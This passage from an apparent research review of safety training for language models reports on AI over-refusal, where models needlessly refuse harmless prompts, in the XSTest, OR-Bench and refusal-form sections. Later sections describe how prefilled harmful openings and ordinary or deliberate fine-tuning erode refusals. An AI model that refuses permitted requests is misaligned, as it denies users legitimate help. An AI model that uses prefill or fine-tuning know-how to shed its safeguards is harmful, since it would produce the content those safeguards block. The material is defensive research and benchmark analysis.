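Training on DirectRefusal may hurt capability because it teaches the model to stop thinking after one sentence, which is too little for problems that need hundreds. Short reasoning can't be the only cause, though, because R1-ACT's examples do reason about whether a request is harmful, and training on them did almost as much damage.

Xie and colleagues tested whether safety data harms reasoning less when it resembles the model's own writing. They had s1.1-7B put the reasoning and answers in each dataset into its own words, then trained it on the result. Rewriting raised reasoning accuracy from 18.5% to 48.7% for DirectRefusal and from 21.1% to 42.3% for R1-ACT, while average safety stayed above 96%. Accuracy for STAR-1 rose by only 3.4 points, and all three models remained well below the original model's 57.8%. Rewriting DirectRefusal also replaced a single repeated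 sentence with varied reasoning, so variety may explain some of the recovery. The scores are also noisy, as two models apparently trained on 600 unmodified examples scored 16.4% and 29.0%.

Another explanation is forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites parameters that older skills depend on. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on human preferences. Merging models was the study's best remedy, but it didn't eliminate the losses. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) compares its own remedy with replay, the classic remedy, which here means mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data.

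Forgetting would explain why the amount of safety training matters. As Xie and colleagues raised the number of unmodified DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Just ten examples had raised safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, so most of the later examples damaged reasoning while adding little safety. Unlike the loss of reasoning, over-refusal was already high after ten examples, when the model refused about half of the harmless XSTest prompts.

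Safety and reasoning can also pull the parameters in opposite directions, a conflict that Sun and colleagues correct for during training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) finds a related conflict behind needless refusals. Most of the parameter change caused by harmful examples lies along a small set of directions linked to refusal. For 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts that models wrongly refused, the pull towards refusal along those directions was stronger than all the other effects of the same update. The calculated effects correlated only weakly with the actual changes (0.24 to 0.37), and the paper does not claim that this conflict is the only cause of needless refusals.

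### Why other studies find little or no cost

Lambert and colleagues found no measurable loss from the safety data in Tülu 3's broad training mix, and Zhao and colleagues' safety mid-training raised general scores. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding alignment data to the pretraining mix had only a marginal effect on general abilities.

These results are compatible with a large loss of capability in reasoning models, because the experiments were very different. Tülu 3 started from a base model and trained it to chat and refuse at the same time, with more than seven general examples for every safety example. Huang and colleagues started from a model that could already reason and then trained it only on refusals.

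The two sides also use different comparison models. The Tülu 3 team compared its model with a general-only control, while Huang and colleagues compared theirs with the model before safety training, as Sun and colleagues' definition requires. Under the second comparison, any damage from further training counts as an effect of the safety data, even if other data would have caused it too. Training s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmless examples in an equally unfamiliar style would show how much of the loss is due to safety, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report such a control.

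Mixing in general data doesn't always prevent the loss. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trained finished chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on safety data mixed with various general datasets. With every general dataset, larger safety gains came with larger losses elsewhere. The small LIMA dataset gave both the largest safety gain and the largest loss. A likely reason is that public general data is weaker than the data the developers had used, so more training on it makes a finished chat model worse. This wouldn't apply to a base model, which hasn't had the developers' chat training.

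*SafeSteer* (2026) concludes more broadly that "naive data mixing" can't solve the problem, because a baseline called DPO-Mix sometimes made models less safe. In the earlier study it cites for the same result, DPO-Mix combines helpfulness and safety preference labels from a single safety dataset, so it doesn't test the effect of adding ordinary chat, mathematics and code data.

*SafeSteer* trains the model on answers it writes during training and uses no general data. General scores barely changed, moving from 71.7 to 71.4 on Qwen3-4B and from 68.9 to 69.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. Lee and colleagues also trained models on safe reasoning that the models had written themselves, and Qwen3-4B's reasoning score rose. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that RL improved both safety and reasoning where SFT had damaged reasoning. All three approaches keep the training text close to what the model already writes, which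 supports Xie and colleagues' explanation. RL doesn't always prevent capability loss, though, as the next method's tests show.

### Null-space constrained policy optimisation

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called NSPO. To protect general skills, NSPO limits RL to parameter changes that have almost no effect on general tasks.

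Each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. Let the columns of K be the inputs that reach a layer when the model reads general text. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then:

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

The layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same. Updates with this property lie in the null space of K.

A two-dimensional example shows how NSPO removes part of an update. Suppose one row of weights is (2, 1), every general input is a multiple of (1, 1), and safety training proposes adding (3, 1) to that row. The part of this update along (1, 1) is (2, 2). NSPO subtracts that part and adds only the remainder, (1, −1).

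| Input | Output before | After the full update | After the projected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text, (5, 5) | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Harmful request, (3, 1) | 7 | 17 | 9 |

The projected update does not change the general output, and it moves the output for the harmful request in the intended direction, though by 2 instead of 10. If the harmful request's input had also been a multiple of (1, 1), the projected update would not have changed its output. The method therefore relies on harmful requests producing inputs that differ from those of general text.

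In a real layer with thousands of dimensions, few directions are completely unused. Niu and colleagues pass 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and calculate KKᵀ, which has the same null space as K but is much smaller. They split KKᵀ into directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the general inputs lie along that direction. Directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005 form the columns of a matrix Û, and multiplying each safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ projects it onto them. The projected gradient never points against the original, because their inner product equals the projected gradient's squared length, which can't be negative.

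Sun and colleagues remove the reasoning component of a safety update only when safety and reasoning conflict. NSPO removes every part of the update that lies along the directions that general inputs use, even changes that might help. It also drops the KL penalty, which would pull the model back towards its less safe starting point.

Niu and colleagues trained two finished chat models on about 11,000 examples, with rewards from the classifier Llama Guard 4. In the table, DPO-S is DPO with safety labels, and BFPO is a preference method that mixes safety and general data. Lower is better in the first two results columns, and higher is better in the other three.

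| Model and training | HarmBench ASR | SORRY-Bench ASR | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| DPO-S | 5.7 | 14.8 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 22.9 |
| BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 28.1 |
| NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
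| DPO-S | 18.3 | 40.9 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 74.3 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 71.7 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

NSPO made both models much safer with almost no change in knowledge or mathematics. BFPO's mixed data also protected general skills, but BFPO improved safety less. In a separate test, RL with neither the projection nor the KL penalty improved safety but clearly damaged general skills. Adding the penalty back protected those skills but removed much of the safety gain.

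Capability loss also depends on the starting model. DPO-S lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 13 points and Qwen's by only one, but it hardly made Qwen safer either, so it may have changed Qwen less. The same method on the same model can also give conflicting results. Niu and colleagues found that another baseline, W-DOOR, lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score by about one point, while *SafeSteer* reports that it cut the model's average general score from 63.6 to 37.8. The two studies averaged different tests, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the measured loss depends on training settings. In Niu and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF raised Llama's HarmBench attack success rate from 7.5% to 41.3%, so their baseline results may understate how well those methods can perform.

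NSPO's guarantee covers only the sampled inputs, and only approximately, because those inputs still have small components in the directions it uses. A larger sample protects general skills better but leaves less room for safety training. The sample contains no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so nothing in the method specifically keeps the model from refusing them, and the main results include no test of over-refusal. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary instructions, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

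### XSTest and OR-Bench

Models rarely refuse ordinary prompts needlessly, so a test of over-refusal needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) measured false rejections on general instructions, so it could miss most over-refusal.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense ("kill time"), some name a harmless target ("kill weeds"), and others ask for definitions, historical facts or the private details of fictional characters. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. The unsafe prompts reveal which models answer the safe ones only because they answer everything.

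Three of the researchers labelled the responses, and each response received two labels. They separated full refusals from partial ones, such as a response that lectured on the dangers of "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Safe, fully refused | Safe, partly refused | Unsafe, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 |
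| Llama 2 70B chat, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 |

Röttger and colleagues blame refusals of harmless requests on "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to words like "kill" instead of the whole request. They also warn that XSTest is better at revealing such refusals than at ruling them out. Its prompts are short English questions, and a model that answers them all may still refuse harder ones.

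Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used language models to build a much larger test:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
2. After the removal of duplicates, it rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but might still provoke a refusal.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. A prompt that they rejected could still qualify if another model's answer to it turned out to be safe.

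Cui and colleagues selected a hard set of about 1,000 prompts from the about 80,000 that passed, choosing ones that at least three leading models had refused. They added 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything. Their example of a borderline request that a model should answer is a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

One model can score very differently on the two tests. Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts but refused 37.7% of OR-Bench's hard set. XSTest mostly checks whether a model misreads a word, which newer models seldom do. *ORFuzz* (2025) found that Mistral v0.3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 refused none of XSTest's safe prompts. The user's intent is less clear in OR-Bench's prompts, and its hard set contains only prompts that several models had already refused, so a high refusal rate on it doesn't mean that a model often refuses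 everyday questions.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, which suggests that some still refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words. Its judges agreed closely on what counted as over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on borderline harmful answers (0.36). The choice of prompts therefore seems to matter more than the choice of judge when measuring needless refusals.

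Some of the prompts that OR-Bench labels harmless aren't. *ORFuzz* reports that people rated one of them, a question about expressing controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection", as almost certainly toxic. Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the prompts that passed their filter are harmful, whereas *How I Aligned Your Model* puts the share at about 20%. The share may be higher in the hard set than in the full set, because several good models would refuse harmful prompts.

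### How the form of a refusal affects over-refusal

Besides removing the stock refusal phrase, Kim and Kim varied its position and what the explanation mentioned. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered, so higher is better for XSTest and lower is better for MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests.

| Form of the refusals in training | Llama, XSTest safe prompts | Llama, MaliciousInstruct | Mistral 7B, XSTest safe prompts | Mistral 7B, MaliciousInstruct |
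|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then explanation | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Explanation, then stock phrase | 60 | 4 | 60 | 2 |
| Stock phrase only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Explanation that avoids naming the request | 66 | 2 | 69 | 3 |
| Explanation that names the request | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Moving the stock phrase to the end of the refusal helped both models, and explanations that named the request ("counterfeiting money is illegal") helped most. Such explanations tie the refusal to what the user wants to do. If every refusal opens with the same sentence, the model can easily learn to produce that sentence whenever a prompt contains an alarming word.

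Even an opening that isn't a refusal can reduce how many safe prompts a model answers. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, Llama answered only 44% of the safe prompts, compared with 71% for explanations alone. Replacing the stock phrase with 15 variants raised the figure to 55%.

In another experiment, they added the stock phrase only to refusals of requests containing a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" hardly changed. The evidence is weaker for "money", because answers to harmless money questions fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen.

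The form of the refusals had no consistent effect on scores in six tests of general ability. Llama averaged 54.1% with the phrase and explanation and 53.3% with the explanation alone, while Mistral averaged 47.1% and 47.7%. This fits Xie and colleagues' results, in which needless refusals and lost reasoning ability didn't rise and fall together.

### Plotting safety against over-refusal

A low attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the rate of needless refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes a method with an ASR of 5.46% that refused 75.96% of harmless prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that the two rates also need different judges. A harm classifier correctly labels the refusal of a harmless question as safe, so it misses the over-refusal.

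A graph can show each model as a point, with the share of harmless prompts it refuses on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful prompts it refuses on the vertical axis. The best position is the top left. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the two rates had a rank correlation of 0.89, so most models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones. Mislabelling may account for some of this, because a safe model would rightly refuse a harmful prompt that had been labelled harmless.

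One model can occupy many points on the graph. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gradually strengthened internal signals linked to refusal and found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The gap between the two rates was widest at medium strength and closed as the model approached refusing everything. These points trace a curve. Training improves the model's judgement only if it lifts the curve, so that the model refuses more harmful prompts at the same rate of needless refusals.

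A new method is clearly better than the old model if it is safer and refuses fewer harmless prompts. If it is safer but refuses more of them, testers need to know how safe the old model would have been at that higher refusal rate. *The Safety Operator* (2026), for example, adjusts how strongly a safety instruction affects a model.

| Setting | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 26.5 | 11.6 |
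| Ordinary safety instruction | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| Best adjusted version | 9.1 | 20.9 |

No adjusted version improved both ASR and needless refusals, but the best one probably achieved a better trade-off between them than the ordinary instruction did. The ordinary instruction lowered ASR by about 1.6 points for each extra point of needless refusals. At that rate, the adjusted version's further 1.3 points of refusals would have lowered ASR to 11.7%, but ASR fell to 9.1%. Returns normally shrink as a model becomes more cautious, which strengthens the case for a better trade-off. The evidence is still modest because 9.1% was the best result from ten versions tested.

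For each method, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) plots how often every tested setting refuses harmful and harmless prompts. It keeps the settings that no other setting beats on both measures, and compares methods only where they refuse fewer than 10% of harmless prompts. Its own method refused 92.8% of harmful prompts and 3.0% of harmless ones. One rival had to refuse more than 22% of harmless prompts to refuse as many harmful ones.

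A single combined score is easier to report but hides the balance between unsafe answers and needless refusals. *SLIM* (2026) averages the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. Its Gemma model refused 58.6% of harmful prompts and 5.6% of harmless ones, for a score of 76.5. A model that refused 95% of harmful prompts and 42% of harmless ones would get the same score. Röttger and colleagues argue that unsafe answers are the more serious error and that some needless refusals are acceptable if they make a model much safer.

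In Kim and Kim's study, training Mistral on explanations that named the request, rather than on stock refusal phrases, cut its needless refusals on XSTest from 51% to 17%. But its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct. The exchange looks favourable, but it doesn't prove that explanations improve the trade-off between needless refusals and harmful compliance. A stricter test would add explanation-only examples until both models complied with harmful requests equally often, then compare how many harmless questions each refused.

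## Do the safety gains survive further training?

The safety gains may not survive further training. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it again, for example to summarise messages or write database queries, and the published safety score applies only to the original parameters. In several experiments, such fine-tuning made chat models less safe even though every training example was harmless. Anyone with the parameters can also remove the safety training on purpose, at little cost.

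### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. Refusals begin in much the same way. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

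One experiment tested how much the opening of an answer matters by giving base models the start of a refusal and letting them continue. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

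Neither model had been through safety training. In ordinary text, people who decline to do something seldom go on to do it, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore reach a low attack success rate (ASR) just by making refusal openings more likely. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x shows why this is fragile:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁)

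If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is 1. The model then passes any test in which it chooses its own first word, but it has no safeguard once an answer has started badly.

Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in real chat models by comparing them with their base models one token at a time. Their measure was the KL divergence, the same quantity that limits drift in the objective behind DPO. For a single token position it is:

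KL = Σᵥ p_chat(v) log(p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the chat model assigns high probability to tokens that the base model rates as unlikely. Suppose the only possible tokens are "cannot" and "can". If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80, the divergence is 1.34. If the chat model gives them 0.60 and 0.40 and the base model gives them 0.50 and 0.50, the divergence is 0.02.

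They ran harmful answers to the 330 instructions through both models of each pair. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the two models diverged much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

Some of that decline would probably appear in any pair of models, because the preceding text limits what can follow. But training can reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 safety examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. This sharply increased the divergence at later tokens. When testers supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model continued harmfully 42% to 57% of the time, and the retrained model did so 3% to 5% of the time. The retrained model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 49.5%, down from 51.8% for the original.

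Later results support the idea that the opening of a response matters, but they complicate the explanation of why. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the opening that made Olmo 3's base model safer prompted it to reason about the request rather than starting a refusal. The explanation is also complicated by reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering and may form the decision to refuse over hundreds of tokens. The 2024 study covered only models that answer directly.

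### What harmless fine-tuning does

If safety depends on a few opening tokens, ordinary fine-tuning can easily disturb it. Database queries and summaries begin immediately with their content, so training on thousands of them teaches the model to begin by complying. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI. They also tried a version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that protects the first five tokens of each answer.

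| Fine-tuning task | Llama 2 7B Chat, ordinary SFT | Llama 2 7B Chat, protected | Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary SFT | Gemma 1.1 7B, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – | 1.8 | – |
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Llama became far less safe on two of the tasks, while Gemma hardly changed on any of them. The protected version multiplies the update for each token by a weight:

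w = 2σ(β log(p_chat / p_new))

Here p_chat is the probability that the original chat model gives the correct token, and p_new is its probability under the model in training. The two are equal at the start, so w is 1. Once training has made a token about 2.7 times as probable, w falls to 0.24 if β is 2, but only to 0.95 if β is 0.1. The team set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 from the sixth onwards, so training soon has little effect on the opening but continues to change the rest. Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% with this method and 41.7% with ordinary SFT. On the other two tasks, the scores differed by less than two points.

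The losses can be much larger when one task follows another. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models on code completion, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples of each task. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's layers and leaves the original parameters fixed. ASR on 240 HarmBench requests rose in every order, from 5.8% to an average of 33.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B.

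Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on the order of the three training tasks. Training on the science questions left it at 10.4% when they came first, but at an average of 47.7% when they came last. Testing a model after training it on each task alone would therefore not predict how safe it is after all three.

Part of the change is that the model became more likely to answer any prompt, harmful or not. The original Llama model refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, but only 12.3% after training on the three tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fairly call the rise in ASR safety erosion, but the same training also fixed most of the model's serious over-refusal. Their results don't show whether the model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just less likely to refuse either.

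### Does the training objective matter?

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning a chat model on useful tasks. The researchers measured ASR with harmful requests in five adversarial wordings. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B across all the training amounts they tried, from 25,000 tokens upwards.

| Objective | What it does | School mathematics | Engineering, law and cybersecurity |
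|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Copies example answers | 8.5 | 11.9–12.4 |
| DPO | Learns from pairs, with unsafe answers among the rejected ones | 9.1 | 10.9–12.3 |
| ORPO | Combines SFT with pairs of this kind | 6.8 | 11.5–11.9 |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts | 10.1 | 11.2–12.4 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Puts a "safe" or "unsafe" label before each prompt | 9.5 | 10.8–12.3 |
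| KL-regularised | Penalises drift from the original model | 11.5 | 11.0–12.0 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective hardly affects safety in short runs but largely determines it in long ones, with SFT and DPO the most damaging. Their graphs for mathematics support this, since the methods start close together and spread out after about 200,000 tokens. The averages are much less clear. Outside mathematics, all six methods' margins of error overlap. In mathematics, SFT has the second-lowest ASR, and the KL penalty, which is supposed to limit damage, has the highest. Averaging short and long runs would hide a difference that appears only in long runs, but it shouldn't reverse the methods' order.

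The six methods also didn't use the same training data. The pairs for DPO and ORPO included unsafe answers marked as worse, which amounts to some safety training. ORPO's low ASR may come as much from those pairs as from its formula, although DPO had them too and did worse. The model trained with ORPO also learned less mathematics. After 800,000 tokens, it had an ASR of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

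Further training changed answers on a personality test as well as refusals. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of correct mathematics solutions, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting gave more answers that matched narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic traits. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change. A method can therefore protect one aspect of safety and not another. Inoculation prompting, for example, did fairly well against adversarial requests but no better than SFT on the personality test.

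### A different result for agents

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected to find the same erosion in models that use tools, but did not find it. The tests came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a drug without saying by how much. A safe agent checks or asks rather than guessing. Judge models score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

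None of the 19 open-weight models that Plaut tried did well on safety, because they usually acted at the first opportunity. The safety training that their developers had given them did not carry over to these tasks. Plaut therefore trained four of them for safety with DPO, then trained the results for helpfulness with DPO, and calculated how much of the safety gain was left:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

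S_both is the safety score after both stages, S_safe is the score after safety training alone, and S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone. With invented scores of 2.3, 2.5 and 1.2, persistence is (2.3 − 1.2)/(2.5 − 1.2), or 85%. Measured persistence averaged 84% and ranged from 64% to 105% across models. When helpfulness training came first, the safety training that followed removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Plaut always tested models with a judge that had not scored their training data, so that learning one judge's quirks would not raise their scores.

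The agent setting can't fully explain this persistence. Plaut cites studies of search agents in which later training, including training for helpfulness, weakened safety. Those studies measured whether the agent complied with harmful requests.

DPO does not protect safety by itself either. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, DPO on general answer quality made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose under DPO much as it did under SFT. The behavior that the preference pairs reward may matter more than the choice between DPO and SFT. In Plaut's data, helpfulness scores had almost no correlation with safety scores, so the helpfulness pairs put little pressure on the model to become less cautious. By contrast, a set of task examples in which the assistant always complies steadily pushes the model toward compliance.

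Whether safety survives further training probably depends most on how safety is measured. A refusal in a chat is useless to the person asking, so training for helpfulness directly discourages refusals. In ToolEmu, an agent that looks up the facts before acting can earn full marks for both safety and helpfulness. Plaut suggests that this overlap lets safety survive. But across all the training runs, models that gained safety lost helpfulness in proportion (R² = 0.77), and none learned to do well at both, which counts against this explanation. It's also possible that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo the safety gains, which Plaut doubts but hasn't ruled out. A better test would fine-tune the same safety-trained agents on ordinary tasks and then measure both risky actions and compliance with harmful requests.

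### Removing the examples that do the damage

If harmless-looking data weakens safety, a developer could try to find the responsible examples and leave them out. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, do this for the Tülu 3 mix and call the result SafeTulu. Their method relies on gradients. The gradient g of an example is the direction in parameter space that makes that example's answer more probable. A small training step of size η on example z changes the log-probability of some unsafe answer u by about:

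η (g_z · g_u)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z makes the unsafe answer more likely, whatever z is about. For example, if the gradient for z is (2, 1) and the gradient for the unsafe answer is (1, 1), their dot product is 3, so training on z would make the unsafe answer more likely. If the gradient for z were (1, −2) instead, the dot product would be −1, and training on z would make the unsafe answer slightly less likely.

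Calculating full gradients for a large dataset would take too long, so Reddy and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and kept only compressed gradients from its last four blocks of layers. This let them process the whole Tülu 3 mix in about an hour on eight GPUs. They then compared each example in the mix with 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely.

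The table shows the effect of removing different shares of the training examples before training Llama 3.2 1B. The ASR is measured on adversarial prompts that an automated attack tailored to the model. The last column shows the results when a judge model read the examples and chose which to remove.

| Share removed | ASR, chosen by gradient | ASR, chosen by a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
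| 5% | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| 40% | 39.0 | 43.0 |

With 20% removed, ASR also fell from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 48.3% to 41.3% for Olmo 2 1B. The paper's headline "up to 22%" is the relative reduction for Qwen, or 10.7 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, ASR fell from 11.7% to 7.0%, but removing 20% at random also lowered it, to 9.7%. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed about the same, as did needless refusals on OR-Bench. The improvement was only three to seven points against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns.

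The method discarded about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two of the three safety datasets in the mix. This is odd because Lambert and colleagues found that these datasets, together with CoCoNot, made the model much safer. Perhaps the method discarded them because a refusal to discuss a crime produces a gradient partly like that of an answer about the crime. This similarity may also explain why removing 40% of the mix made things worse.

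Other removed examples had no obvious link to harm and more often contained Python error messages, short arithmetic word problems or simple requests for code. Reddy and colleagues speculate that direct answers teach a habit of immediate compliance, but they present these patterns as only suggestive. They haven't removed one kind of example at a time. They also don't report how safe the models were before training on Tülu 3, so the experiment shows that the choice of examples affects safety but doesn't show how much safety loss the filter prevents.

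### Replaying safety examples

Whoever fine-tunes a model can also replay safety examples by mixing some into the new data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples from WildJailbreak to each of their three tasks, 350 of them harmful requests and 150 harmless look-alikes. They used these examples in two ways. The model could learn to write the refusals and helpful answers in the dataset, or it could learn to match the scores that the original chat model gave each possible token. The combined loss is:

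L = L_task + βL_answers + αL_match

Setting α or β to zero turns off one of the two methods. The table shows percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: ASR | Harmless refused (XSTest) | Harmless refused (OR-Bench hard) | Mistral 7B: ASR | Harmless refused (XSTest) | Harmless refused (OR-Bench hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
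| Tasks only | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Replay, learning the answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Replay, matching the original | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |

Matching the original model keeps its behaviour almost unchanged, including its faults. Llama stayed safe but still refused most of OR-Bench's hard prompts, while Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Training on the answers made both models safer than they had ever been, but they then refused about a quarter of XSTest's harmless prompts. Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Mistral's refusal rate on the hard prompts fell by 11 to 15 points, and its ASR rose by one to six points.

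Matching the original suits open releases well, because anyone with the chat model's parameters can calculate its scores. The KL penalty may have done so little in the comparison of objectives because it was weak and kept the model close to the original on mathematics and engineering prompts, whereas replay compares the two models on harmful requests and their look-alikes.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found that a safe model doesn't have to keep the original's internal signal for refusal, a direction in its activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Mistral, matching the original preserved this direction almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is identical), yet ASR was 46.7%. Learning the answers changed the direction much more (0.72) but brought ASR down to 1.0%. Checking that the signal has survived therefore can't replace testing the model's answers.

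### Patching a model afterwards

Replay requires the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers may instead want to repair them afterwards, without knowing what the customers' data contained. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train one patch for each original model and add it to every fine-tuned version:

θ_deployed = θ_fine-tuned + φ

The patch φ is a LoRA add-on. Each round of training slightly damages a copy of the model using a mix of harmful and ordinary data, then freezes that copy and adjusts the patch so that the patched model refuses harmful requests and still does ordinary tasks. The patch therefore has to work on increasingly damaged models. In Li and colleagues' tests, a badly damaged model with the patch gave safe answers 100% of the time under the full method, 16% when the patch was trained only on the undamaged model,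 and 9% when it was trained only on the final damaged copy.

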